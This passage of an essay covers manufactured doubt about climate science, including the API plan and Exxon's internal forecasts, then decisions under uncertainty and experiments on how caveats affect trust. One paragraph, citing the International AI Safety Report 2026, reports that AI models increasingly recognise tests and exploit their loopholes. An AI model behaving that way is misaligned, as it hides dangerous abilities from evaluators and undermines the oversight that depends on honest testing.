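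Under the plan, the data centre would also answer claims from "scientific alarmists". Luntz called supporters of Kyoto who warned of disaster "Calamity Janes". In 1997 Lee Raymond, who ran Exxon, said that some of "today's prophets of doom" had predicted an ice age in the 1970s. Only about 14% of the peer-reviewed papers published between 1965 and 1977 had anticipated cooling. Such labels draw attention away from the evidence and towards the temperament of the person presenting it. They probably hurt scientists more than they would hurt politicians, if Brysse and colleagues are right that scientists regard drama as a professional failing.

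Walker's plan shows what the planners intended, but not how much of it they carried out. It leaked almost at once, and by 27 April 1998 a member of the House of Representatives was attacking it on the floor (Congressional Record, 1998). The effects of such campaigns are also hard to measure. *Influence and seepage*, a manuscript on climate denial, reports that half of the public recognised in 2010 that most scientists agreed on climate change, and that the share was still below 70% by 2016. The planners had hoped for this confusion, though party loyalty and ordinary inattention could have caused some of it.

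### What Exxon's scientists had told their managers

A company that repeats doubts it shares is at worst being selective, but repeating them is harder to excuse if its own scientists had given it firmer conclusions. The best evidence of this concerns Exxon and comes from *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, a 2023 review in *Science* by Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes.

They searched 32 internal documents from 1977 to 2002 and 72 peer-reviewed papers by company scientists for forecasts of global temperature. They found 16 forecasts in 12 documents, seven internal memos and five published papers. Twelve of the forecasts came from models that Exxon's scientists had built or run, usually with academics. They converted the graphs into numbers and compared each forecast with the temperatures measured from its publication to 2019, or to the end of the forecast if that came sooner.

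The team counted a forecast as accurate if its warming trend matched the measured one within the margins of error. Ten of the 16 passed, and 12 passed once the team corrected for actual greenhouse gas levels, as Hausfather's team had done. Some documents had high, middle and low scenarios. When the team treated each graph or table as a single forecast, ten of 12 passed on temperature alone. These counts give the paper's headline range of 63% to 83%.

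A forecast with a wide margin of error passes this test more easily, so the team also calculated a skill score, which compares a forecast's errors with those of a prediction of no warming. A perfect forecast scores 100%, and one no better than predicting no warming scores zero. The 16 forecasts averaged 67%, and Exxon's own models did slightly better. Hansen's 1988 forecasts scored between 38% and 66% on the same temperature measure. On average, the company's scientists expected 0.20 degrees of warming per decade, while the academic and government models that Hausfather's team had checked averaged 0.19.

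A forecast can come true by luck, and nobody in 1982 could check a forecast for 2019, so the company scientists' views at the time are better evidence of what they knew. Their forecasts agreed closely, with a margin of about 21% around the average, similar to the 16% for academic models, and none of the scientists suggested that human-caused warming would not happen. In ten internal reports and one paper from 1979 to 1985, they estimated when the warming would stand out from natural variation. The middle estimate was 2000, give or take five years. In 1995, the IPCC announced that it had detected a human effect on the climate.

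Exxon's public position was different. In a 1988 memo, an employee proposed that the company "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. In 2000 Raymond, by then head of the merged ExxonMobil, wrote that science could not confirm that fossil fuels had caused any significant warming. Five years later he talked on television about sunspots and the wobble of the Earth. In 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, still described the main drivers of climate change as uncertain.

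Exxon rejects the charge. Its spokesman Todd Spitler told Fortune (2023) that those who talk about how "Exxon Knew" are "wrong in their conclusions". He said the company's understanding had developed alongside that of other scientists, and its research had led to more than 150 papers, 50 of them peer-reviewed. Michigan Public (2023) noted that Exxon had responded before the study came out and had not addressed the study's specifics. In 2019 the company won a trial in New York over whether it had misled investors about climate change, according to a news story reposted in the University of Notre Dame's *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s*.

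Spitler's reply is a good answer to the claim that Exxon kept all its research secret, since five of the 12 documents were published papers. But it makes Raymond's statements harder to explain. If the company's understanding had kept pace with the field, by 2005 it should have accepted that humans were warming the planet. The study cannot show what Raymond read or believed, although one 1982 briefing containing a forecast circulated widely among Exxon's managers. Supran and Oreskes are not neutral either, because they have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, which they disclose in the paper. Anyone who distrusts them can at least compare the old graphs with the temperature record.

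### Why the same method kept working

In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), Oreskes and Conway argued that the campaigns shared people as well as methods. A few physicists who had made their names in Cold War science disputed the evidence on tobacco smoke, acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming in turn, with help from industry and conservative think tanks. On this account, they fought the science mainly because it supported environmental rules, which they saw as a threat to the free market.

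The list of people behind the API plan fits this thesis. It includes Jeffrey Salmon of the Marshall Institute, a think tank that three of these physicists had founded, and Steve Milloy of The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, which a public relations firm had set up for the tobacco company Philip Morris. The Center for Climate Change Communication's *America Misled* (2023) likewise describes the fossil-fuel industry's tactics as "straight out of the tobacco industry's playbook", but Oreskes co-wrote it, as well as the Exxon study and the paper by Brysse and colleagues. Their agreement therefore counts for less than agreement among independent works would, and the industry's own documents are better evidence.

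If Oreskes and Conway are right about motive, some of the doubters were sincere. They wanted the science to be weak and may have persuaded themselves that it was. *Scientific Certainty Argumentation Methods (SCAMs)* (2008), by the sociologists William Freudenburg, Robert Gramling and Debra Davidson, describes a method that works whether or not the people using it are sincere. Most scientific findings are matters of probability, and some ambiguity nearly always remains. If an agency may not act until the evidence is unambiguous, opponents of a rule can delay it, often for decades, by pointing to the ambiguity, without ever having to show that the product is safe. The acronym suggests fraud, but a person who honestly believes in waiting for certainty can make the same argument. The paper shows that a demand for certainty favours whoever profits from the way things are, though this does not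 settle whether waiting is ever rational.

### Did the doubts change the scientists?

The psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky thinks the campaigns also affected the scientists they targeted. *Seepage*, his 2015 paper with Oreskes and colleagues, argued that contrarian talk had leaked into scientists' own thinking, even among those who were publicly rebutting it. As a result, according to the University of Bristol press release *How climate science denial affects the scientific community*, scientists came to "overstate uncertainty and under-communicate knowledge".

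Lewandowsky and colleagues proposed three ways this could happen. Under *stereotype threat*, a scientist whom critics call an alarmist becomes more cautious to avoid fitting the description. *Pluralistic ignorance* occurs when a loud minority makes each scientist think colleagues are more doubtful than they are. The *third-person effect* is the belief that propaganda sways other people more than oneself. A scientist who fears the public has fallen for a contrarian claim may keep addressing it and end up discussing the subject in the contrarians' terms.

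Lewandowsky and colleagues used the temperature record of the previous 15 years as their example. Contrarians claimed that global warming had stopped after the very hot year of 1998, and climate scientists began to publish papers on a "pause" or "hiatus". Lewandowsky's group took this as a sign that the contrarians' talking point had shaped research.

Climate scientists disagreed about the paper. Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M University said that its results "strike a chord with me", while Richard Betts, who led work on climate impacts at the UK Met Office, criticised it at length, according to Lewandowsky's account in Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Voices from the climate community on "seepage"*. An obvious alternative explanation is that a run of years with slow surface warming raises real questions, such as how much heat the oceans are taking up, which researchers would have wanted to answer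 even without contrarians. Scientists can also use a critic's word without accepting the critic's view. A more convincing case would show that scientists treated slow and fast periods differently, and looked for special explanations only when warming fell behind the forecasts. The paper claims only that these pressures "may" alter what scientists say. It describes a plausible psychological process and an example that fits it, but the example does not show that contrarians caused the change.

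### Telling manufactured doubt from honest dissent

Honest scientists voice many of the same doubts as paid campaigns. Schneider himself said in 1988 that nobody could blame that summer's drought on the greenhouse effect. The wording of a doubt is therefore a poor guide to whether someone manufactured it, and the doubter's behavior is a better one.

The most damning evidence is private knowledge that contradicts public claims, and the case against Exxon rests on it. The API plan is weaker evidence on its own than its reputation suggests, because Walker's team said much the same things in private that they planned to say in public, including that "most true climate scientists" agreed with them. The plan looks worse beside Exxon's forecasts, since Randy Randol, who helped write it, worked for the company. Outsiders usually need a leak or a court order to compare private knowledge with public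 claims, and by then the delay may have lasted decades.

Hidden funding is easier to discover, but money alone does not make research wrong. Exxon paid for some of the most accurate climate forecasts of its day. Secrecy about funding is a better warning sign. The cigarette companies signed the Frank Statement in their own names, so readers could see who was speaking. The public relations firm behind Milloy's coalition, however, planned to find outside money to help conceal that Philip Morris was the coalition's main funder.

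Anyone can check, without a leaked memo, whether a doubter's standard of proof rises as the evidence comes in. It helps to ask early what evidence would be enough and see what the person says once it arrives. Exxon's scientists had expected the human effect to become visible around 2000. The IPCC reported it in 1995, and with more confidence in later assessments, but in 2005 Raymond still found the data "not compelling". A rising standard can come from stubbornness as well as strategy, so some sincere people will fail this test too. Someone who accepts that the planet is warming and asks what cutting emissions will cost should not fail it, because that person has moved on to a new question.

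## Is uncertainty a reason to wait?

Sincere people, as well as tobacco and oil companies, argue that governments should wait when the science is uncertain. This argument is incomplete because an uncertain danger could turn out worse than expected as well as milder, and waiting helps only if something useful happens in the meantime. Much depends on whether better evidence will arrive while action can still work.

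Waiting also has effects. Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues (2014) point out in *Scientific uncertainty and climate change* that a country that postpones emission cuts keeps adding carbon dioxide to the atmosphere. Postponing a decision about a new bridge, by contrast, leaves things as they were.

### How doubt can raise the expected harm

Suppose the damage from warming equals the square of the number of degrees. If the world is certain to warm by 3 degrees, the damage is 9. If there is an even chance of 1 degree or 5, the average warming is still 3, but the damage will be either 1 or 25, for an average of 13. The average is higher because 5 degrees does 16 more damage than 3 degrees, while 1 degree does only 8 less.

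The general rule is Jensen's inequality, which the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen published in 1906. It applies to any convex function f, one that curves upwards so that each further step adds more than the last. If X is uncertain, the average of f(X) is greater than f evaluated at the average of X. When f(X) is X squared, the difference equals the variance of X, which is 4 in this example.

Lewandowsky and colleagues applied the inequality to climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. They simulated a range of possible values with an average of 3 degrees and changed only the spread. Raising the standard deviation from 0.5 to 2.5 degrees increased the average damage from 9.27 to 14.83. The chance of more than 5 degrees of warming rose from 0.06% to 14.5%, and the chance of less than 2 degrees rose from about 1% to 42.5%. Average damage still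 increased because damage accelerates with warming, so the high values add more damage than the low values avoid. Economists' damage curves generally accelerate in this way. On one that Nordhaus favoured, an even chance of 1 or 5 degrees causes, on average, about 1.8 times as much damage as a certain 3 degrees.

The team also gave an example that needs no damage curve. If the sea is certain to rise by half a metre, a town can keep its flood risk constant by raising its dikes half a metre. If half a metre is only the central estimate, with a standard deviation of 36 centimetres, the town has to raise them by about a metre. Floods become more frequent so quickly as the sea rises that the higher possible rises add more risk than the lower ones remove. In a companion paper, Lewandowsky and colleagues found by simulation that greater uncertainty also makes a given effort to cut emissions more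 likely to miss its temperature target.

They concluded that any appeal to uncertainty about the climate is a reason for more concern about unchecked warming. That is too strong, because the result depends on how damage increases with warming and assumes that average expected warming stays the same. If damage rises in a straight line, a wider range of possible warming doesn't change the expected damage. If damage levels off, as it does for a house that three metres of floodwater would already destroy, a wider range reduces the expected damage.

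The average also has to stay the same. If the certain 3 degrees is replaced with an even chance of 1 or 4, the expected damage falls from 9 to 8.5 because the average drops to 2.5. Many people who cite uncertainty against emission cuts mean that the central estimate is too high. That may well be wrong, but Jensen's inequality doesn't refute it.

Disagreement among experts is a harder case than Lewandowsky and colleagues suggest. They held the average expert's estimate fixed, at a 20% chance of passing some temperature, and varied how widely the individual estimates spread. With a wider spread, more estimates were very high, which they took to mean that greater risks had become more likely. But more estimates were also very low, and weighting the experts equally still gives 20%, so the disagreement does not by itself raise the expected harm. It does matter to a government that has set a maximum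 tolerable risk and wants to be confident of staying below it.

Convexity helps little with an all-or-nothing danger such as human extinction. If the loss is a fixed amount, the expected loss is proportional to its probability, so someone who thinks 1% and 9% are equally likely calculates the same expected loss as someone sure of 5%. The argument for acting on catastrophic AI risk before the evidence is in therefore has to rest mostly on timing.

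### What waiting costs

An illustration with invented numbers shows how timing enters. A government can prevent a disaster for certain by spending 10 now. If it never acts, there is a 5% chance of losing 1,000, which is an expected loss of 50. It can also wait until it learns whether the danger is real. If the danger turns out to be imaginary, it has spent nothing. If it is real, late prevention costs 20 and works with probability *s*. The expected cost of waiting is

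0.05 × (20 + (1 − *s*) × 1,000).

If late prevention works nine times out of ten, waiting costs 6 and is better than spending 10 early. If it works half the time, waiting costs 26, and the government should have spent the 10. The two policies break even when *s*, the probability that late prevention works, is 0.82.

Two people can therefore agree that the probability of disaster is 5% and still disagree about waiting, because one thinks *s*, the chance that late prevention works, is 0.9 and the other thinks it is 0.5. The probability also matters. At 1%, waiting is better unless late prevention almost never works, while at 20% it is better only if late prevention works at least 97% of the time. All of these cases involve uncertainty, so uncertainty alone can't settle whether to wait.

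The example favors waiting in one respect, because it assumes that the truth always comes out before the disaster. Suppose instead that a real danger gives clear warning only 80% of the time, and that prevention then works 90% of the time. The chance of stopping the disaster is 72%, and waiting costs 14.8. Late prevention is as effective as it was when waiting cost 6, but the government never gets to try it in a fifth of the dangerous cases.

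It also understates the case for waiting, because it leaves out preparation. If spending 2 now on monitoring and emergency plans would raise *s* from 0.5 to 0.9, the total cost would be 8, which is less than full prevention and far less than simply waiting. If a government says it needs more evidence, people can reasonably ask what it is doing to get that evidence and prepare for what it may show.

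### The value of keeping a choice open

Waiting has a value of its own when a decision is hard to reverse. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed the development of a wilderness whose worth nobody yet knows. They showed that the chance to learn more gives an extra value to preserving the land for now, even for someone who isn't averse to risk. Later economists call this added value quasi-option value.

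Some made-up figures show where the extra value comes from. Flooding a valley for a reservoir is worth 12. Left alone, the valley is equally likely to be worth 0 or 20, so its average worth is 10. Someone who had to decide now would build the reservoir. But if a year's study will reveal the valley's worth, and nothing is lost by the delay, it is better to wait. Half the time the valley turns out to be worth 20 and is left alone, and half the time it turns out to be worth 0 and the reservoir is built, yielding 12. The average is 16, which is 4 more than building at once.

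This reasoning is the best argument that opponents of early regulation have. A rule may be as hard to undo as a reservoir. Companies build factories and hire lawyers to comply with it, and those that can easily afford to do so may come to like the rule because it keeps out smaller rivals. A treaty can take decades to renegotiate. If the technology is changing quickly, lawmakers may also regulate the wrong thing and use up the money and goodwill they need for a better rule later. On this view, a government that waits a year keeps all its options and will choose with more knowledge.

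Yet the danger may be irreversible as well. A government can repeal a carbon tax, but it can't quickly remove carbon from the air, and extinction is permanent. Quasi-option value favours whichever choice is easier to reverse, and that may be the precaution. In the earlier illustration, suppose the government can pay for prevention in five yearly instalments of 2, is protected for as long as it keeps paying, and learns the truth after the first payment. Acting now then has an expected cost of only 2.4, because there is a 95% chance that the government can stop after one payment. Waiting would be better only if late prevention worked more than 97% of the time, instead of 82%.

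That calculation assumes the government will stop. This is more likely if the law expires unless legislators renew it, though they can renew a bad law out of habit. The objection that a proposed rule would be permanent is therefore a reason to write it differently, but only sometimes a reason to have no rule.

### When one possible outcome is extinction

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to slow its most advanced work. He worried, among other things, that a swarm of AI agents might take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. A later Homeland Security Newswire commentary, *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, objected that such warnings distort judgments about precaution, because almost any sacrifice looks tolerable once human extinction is a possible outcome. But the severity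 of an outcome is weak evidence of its probability, and the commentary mainly called for analysts to examine capability, likelihood and consequence separately.

If the loss in the earlier illustration were a billion instead of 1,000, a probability of one in ten million would be enough to justify spending 10. A probability of one in ten billion would not, and nobody can tell by argument which of these probabilities a danger without precedent has. The same method can also support opposite policies. A ban on advanced AI might, by some unlikely route, prevent the discovery that would have saved humanity from something else, and if that loss were large enough, even this remote chance would seem a decisive reason against the ban.

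The numbers are also unreliable. Hegemon's *We're all going to die?*, a political scientist's newsletter essay, points out that there are no past cases from which to calculate the odds of extinction, so any percentage is what Schneider called a subjective probability. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* calls for scrutiny of how a catastrophe would actually happen and of the assumptions behind the mathematics. It disclaims any special expertise in AI, but expects such scrutiny to show that the new risks mostly resemble old ones and call for less sweeping remedies.

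These are good reasons to distrust a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous loss. They have less force when the probability is a few per cent, because the decision no longer depends on an astronomical loss. People insure their houses without extraordinary evidence that there will be a fire. A claim that catastrophe is likely needs strong evidence, but much weaker evidence can justify a modest precaution.

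Taking extinction seriously also doesn't commit anyone to paying an unlimited price. Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?* uses a framework that the economist Chad Jones developed before he went to work at Anthropic. In an example with illustrative figures, a driver who would pay at most $500 for an airbag that lowers her chance of dying by one in 20,000 values her life at $10 million. At that rate, she would pay up to $100,000 to remove a 1% chance of being killed by AI. This sum is large but finite, and it would shrink in proportion if the probability were lower or the safety measures only partly worked. It also counts only people now alive. Including all the generations who might follow would make it vastly larger, and much of the objection's force comes from sums of that kind.

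Homeland Security Newswire's own example is a weaker argument for waiting than it first appears. In 1942, physicists working towards the atomic bomb considered whether an explosion might set off a self-sustaining nuclear reaction in the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the air would lose energy faster than the reactions could release it. The first test went ahead three years later. The commentary rightly praises their discipline, since they neither panicked nor dismissed the idea. But they investigated before the test, when a disaster could still have been prevented. They could also calculate from well-understood physics, whereas AI researchers have no comparable theory for predicting what a more capable system will do.

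### The evidence dilemma

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, commissioned a regular scientific assessment of advanced AI. More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, contributed to the second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers (Bengio et al., 2026). AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work or do harm, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed to serious damage.

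The assessment makes no policy recommendations, and the dilemma favours neither side. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) was more specific about the danger of delay, warning that a sudden leap in capabilities could "make mitigation impossible". In the illustration, such a leap would push *s* towards zero.

Bengio and colleagues write that the dilemma is most acute where scientific understanding is weakest. They found robust evidence for some dangers, including harm from AI-generated media and weaknesses in cybersecurity, but had to rely on theory, modelling and laboratory studies for dangers that depend on future capabilities. Based on evidence published before December 2025, they judged that the systems they assessed could not yet permanently escape human control but were improving in relevant abilities. The lack of recorded disasters so far is only weak evidence that future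 systems will be safe.

Collecting the evidence has also become harder. Developers test models before release, but models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed until after release, which weakens the case for waiting for a clear warning, even if the remedies would work well. Unreliable tests also weaken early rules that require developers to pass them.

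Developers have sometimes taken precautions without proof of danger. In 2025, several companies released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A company can relax such safeguards if later tests are reassuring, but it can't undo the release of a model whose weights it has published for anyone to download, because it has no way to recall the copies.

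Another approach is to decide in advance what evidence will trigger action. The first edition described companies and governments developing early-warning systems of this kind, and suggested that they might reduce the dilemma. One advantage is that people agree on a standard of proof before they know whom it will inconvenience. The approach still depends on tests that detect the danger and on enough time between the warning and the harm.

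*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is a Google DeepMind paper on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with a broad range of human-level abilities. The researchers accept that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to backfire, but they reject waiting for conclusive evidence where the harm would be severe. They prepare for some risks now and defer others until they know more about the relevant capabilities. They expect to foresee the deferred risks in time to develop remedies, provided that safety research speeds up in parallel. This expectation is a conditional estimate of *s*, and a reader who doubts that the research will keep up has reason to defer less.

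Even a timely warning may not lead to timely action. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026), which accepts expected-cost reasoning for pandemics but not for AI extinction, describes how governments responded to pandemic warnings. In 2019, a panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people. The panel said adequate preparation would cost one or two dollars per person per year in most countries. Governments had not carried out most of earlier panels' recommendations, and after COVID-19 they still funded only a fraction of what was needed. The essay blames voters, who reward politicians more for spending on relief than for spending on preparation. Estimates of how well late action would work have to allow for this delay as well as for the time it takes to gather evidence.

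## Does admitting uncertainty cost a speaker trust or attention?

In experiments, caveats on average make almost no difference to how much readers trust the source, although Schneider's bind rests on the assumption that they put a speaker at a disadvantage. Vague wording and open disagreement among experts can reduce credibility to some extent, and people are slightly less likely to pass on a finding when the language is uncertain.

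### Trust in the source

In their review *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, Dries, Claudia Schneider and colleagues (2026) pooled 28 experiments. Each compared a message that admitted uncertainty with one that did not, and measured trust in the source. The review found no overall effect on trust. In 23 of the experiments, the difference between the groups was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers also ran an exploratory search for circumstances that changed the result and found none.

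Many of the experiments were flawed. According to Reporterzy.info's *How to reliably report uncertain data. A scientific meta-analysis* (2026), 18 of the 28 had hidden uncertainty in the control text, such as the word "about" or "maybe". If both groups read a hedged text, any effect of hedging will look smaller than it is. In nine studies, the texts also differed in complexity or irrelevant information. Dries and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only the seven studies that had no major flaw and again found no effect, though an analysis of seven studies could easily miss a small one.

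*A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) separated epistemic, consensus and technical uncertainty across 71 studies from 43 articles, with nearly 63,000 participants. It measured effects with *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. If answers on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.4, a *d* of 0.09 is about an eighth of a point. A randomly chosen reader of a text with a caveat would then give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the same text without it about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if the caveat had no effect.

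Guo and colleagues' main results are below. An asterisk marks an effect that they could distinguish from zero, in some cases only just.

| Kind of uncertainty | Effect on credibility (*d*) | Effect on attitudes (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | 0.09* | −0.05 |
| Consensus | −0.08 | −0.12* |
| Technical | −0.06 | −0.15* |

"Attitudes" here means how favourably people view the subject of the message, such as a new food technology. The figure for technical uncertainty and attitudes comes from only three comparisons. None of the three kinds of uncertainty had a clear effect on what people said they intended to do.

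The two reviews are compatible, although they seem to disagree. Dries and colleagues combined all kinds of uncertainty, so small gains and small losses could cancel out. Weighting Guo's three credibility figures by the number of comparisons behind each gives an average of about −0.02, which is close to zero. The reviews also measured different things. A patient can trust a doctor as much as before and still be less keen on a treatment after hearing that its benefits are uncertain. Schneider wanted people to support action as well as trust scientists, so a loss of support matters to his argument, although the loss is small.

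The reviews differ on whether circumstances matter. Guo and colleagues found a slight loss of credibility for health topics (−0.08) but none for the environment or technology. They found a larger loss (−0.15) in countries where people tend to be less comfortable with ambiguity, but most of that evidence came from one multi-country study. With effects this small, two reviews that include different experiments could easily disagree about where they occur.

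### A range or a vague phrase

How a speaker words a caveat seems to matter more than whether they include one. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website.

In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. One group saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 with the single figure, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. The drop for the range could have been due to chance. Trust in the report's writers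 was 4.55, 4.58 and 4.19, in the same order.

Across the four online experiments, the vague sentence reduced trust in the source by a *d* of 0.21, and the range reduced it by 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. Trust in the number itself fell by 0.55 with the vague sentence and 0.15 with the range. That fall may be reasonable, since someone who learns that a figure is approximate should rely on it a little less. It would be worse if people lost trust in the statisticians for admitting the uncertainty, but the range caused almost no such loss.

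The vague sentence also gave readers a stronger impression of uncertainty than the range did, which is reasonable because "somewhat higher or lower" could mean an error of a thousand people or half a million. The two versions therefore differed in how much doubt they conveyed, as well as in how they expressed it. The vague sentence may have reduced trust more partly because it left readers to guess the size of the error.

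A caveat can also be too subtle for readers to notice. When van der Bles and colleagues added only the word "estimated" or "around" to a figure, readers thought it no more uncertain than an unqualified figure. Few readers will notice the doubt a scientist expresses by writing "an estimated 4 feet".

In the BBC experiment in October 2019, the team varied how a live news story presented one unemployment figure. Some readers saw that the rate had risen to 3.9%, others saw "an estimated 3.9%", and a third group saw the estimate with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Among the 1,531 people in the final sample, trust in the figure, the statisticians and the journalist differed little between versions. These readers may have been unusually trusting, since they had chosen to take part, about three-quarters of them were men, and they already rated the statisticians above 5 out of 7.

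Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues tested the effect of adding ranges to COVID-19 statistics in a study of 10,519 people (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). Giving a range may have made the number seem slightly less trustworthy, but it did not affect trust in the source. Vague statements that the number could be higher or lower reduced trust in the source, according to Scimex's *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics*.

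These results are reassuring, but admitting uncertainty did not significantly increase trust in any of van der Bles's five experiments. All five also concerned facts about the past or present, whereas a warning is about the future.

### When nobody knows how bad it could get

In 2019, the psychologist Lauren Howe and colleagues tested how a representative sample of 1,174 American adults responded to predictions about sea level. One group read that the oceans would rise about 4 feet over the next 100 years. A second group also read a worst case, and a third read that the rise could be as little as 1 foot or as much as 7. The share of people with high trust in scientists was 7.9 percentage points higher in the third group than in the first, according to Stanford News' *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019). Adding only the worst case did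 not increase trust.

People who read the full range also considered sea-level rise a more serious problem, Howe reports in *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?* She suggests that they already expected a forecast to be inexact. Someone who hears that tomorrow's high will be 67 degrees Fahrenheit doesn't expect exactly 67. The result counts against the view that scary scenarios work best alone, since adding a few words about the mild case made the warning more persuasive here.

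Half of the participants then read that storm surges could make the effects of sea-level rise "worse in unpredictable ways". This removed the benefit of the range. When scientists admitted that the damage was unpredictable, the share of people with high trust was 4.9 percentage points lower than among those who read only the single estimate.

Howe concluded that scientists could emphasise uncertainty that has clear limits and avoid overwhelming people with factors nobody can quantify. This advice is risky because readers sometimes need to hear about those factors. The IPCC's caveat about ice flow in its 2007 sea-level projection resembled the statement that reduced trust during Howe's experiment, but readers needed the caveat to see how bad the rise might be.

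The experiment also doesn't quite show that people punish scientists for admitting ignorance. The storm-surge statement added a new danger as well as a new unknown, and some readers may have felt that the scientists were piling on bad news. To separate the two, researchers would need to test an unknown that could make the outcome either better or worse. Guo and colleagues' average for epistemic uncertainty was slightly positive, which is another reason to doubt that people generally punish such admissions.

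### What the reader already believes

An average effect near zero can hide larger effects in opposite directions. Dries, McDowell and colleagues tested this in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (2025), with one experiment on COVID-19 vaccines (600 people) and another on changes in extreme weather (1,001 people). Participants first stated what they believed, then read one of two contrasting accounts of the evidence, with or without a statement of uncertainty.

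The more closely the evidence matched a person's beliefs, the more the statement of uncertainty tended to reduce their trust in the information and its source, and the less it matched, the more the statement tended to increase that trust. For example, if a report found that extreme weather is becoming more common, a caveat would tend to make people who already thought so trust the report less and people who doubted it trust the report more. The same pattern appeared on both topics and among people with opposing beliefs.

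If so, a caveat could raise some listeners' trust in the speaker and lower others', leaving the average for a mixed audience unchanged. This may partly explain why the 28 experiments showed no overall effect.

Van der Bles and colleagues found that people for and against immigration reacted similarly to uncertainty about migration figures. But everyone read the same net migration figure, 101,000 people from the European Union. The team asked whether people thought immigration was good for the country, but their answers don't show whether 101,000 was more or less than they expected. Dries and colleagues varied the evidence, so they could compare people whose beliefs it supported with those whose beliefs it contradicted.

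A campaigner who speaks mostly to supporters may therefore learn that caveats reduce trust, while a scientist addressing sceptics may learn that they increase it. But gaining a sceptic's trust does not necessarily change the sceptic's mind. In these experiments, the effects on trust appeared to be independent of the effects on what people believed afterwards.

Readers may also differ in how much uncertainty they like. Strydhorst and Landrum (2026), in *Too sure or not sure enough?*, gave Americans journalism that portrayed brain imaging as either full of uncertainty or close to making mind-reading possible. Their exploratory results suggest that readers with good scientific knowledge may trust a writer more when the writer's uncertainty matches the readers' tolerance for it.

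### If the evidence later changes

Schneider worried in 1988 that a cool summer would discredit scientists who had claimed too much. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues tested a similar situation with 800 people. A fictitious public health authority announced that a new COVID-19 vaccine had no link with inflammation of the heart muscle. Some participants read the announcement with a statement of uncertainty and some without, and then the evidence changed. The team concluded that communicating uncertainty "buffers against a loss of trust when evidence changes", as quoted in Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024).

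Batteux and colleagues found much the same in Britain, in a study described in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*. People read a government announcement about how well a COVID-19 vaccine worked, then learned that it worked less well. Trust in the government's representative generally fell, but less among those who had read an uncertain announcement. People who had read the confident version also became less willing to be vaccinated than those who had read the uncertain one. The uncertain announcement had not necessarily reduced trust at the start.

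A caveat can therefore protect trust in a speaker with little downside. But in both studies the bad news followed soon after the announcement, when people could still remember how it was worded. A scientist interviewed during a hot summer is protected only if the programme broadcasts the caveat and viewers still remember it a year later. The protection also matters only if the bold claim turns out to be wrong, so speakers who are sure they are right, as overconfident people often are, will see little reason to add a caveat.

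### When experts contradict each other

Some of the larger losses of credibility occur when experts disagree in public. In one experiment in *Conflictive Uncertainty*, participants read about a medicine from sources that either gave ambiguous information or conflicted with each other. The average credibility rating was 49 for ambiguous sources and 38 for conflicting ones, an effect size (*d*) of 0.5. When the sources were doctors, the ratings were higher but the gap was about the same, with 62 for ambiguous sources and 51 for conflicting ones.

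*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review by van der Bles and others, discusses an earlier study about a possible link between aluminium and Alzheimer's disease. Sources lost more credibility when experts were evenly split over whether studies showed a link than when all the experts agreed that the matter was uncertain. The review also describes an exception, an experiment on news stories in which people trusted the medical profession more when outside researchers raised the doubts than when the scientists behind the work did. Perhaps people saw the outside criticism as the profession checking its own results.

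These experiments compared disagreement with another form of uncertainty, so they don't show how much credibility experts would lose relative to a confident, united statement. They do suggest that scientists who share a doubt should state it together. When scientists disagree, though, a joint statement can hide the dispute.

A speaker can lose credibility without losing as much support for action. In Guo and colleagues' review, disagreement made attitudes only slightly less favourable and had no clear effect on people's intentions.

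Experiments on the opposite message, that scientists agree, also suggest that people's own views are harder to change than their impressions of what scientists think. A 2022 meta-analysis by Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. A single message about scientific consensus raised people's estimates of how far scientists agree by 0.55 on a measure called *g*, which is nearly the same as *d*, but raised their own belief in the facts by only 0.12. If news of a dispute works the same way in reverse, it would change what people think scientists believe much more than what they believe themselves, but these experiments don't test that. A false impression of disagreement could still matter a great deal to politicians looking for a reason to wait.

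### Does an uncertain message travel less far?

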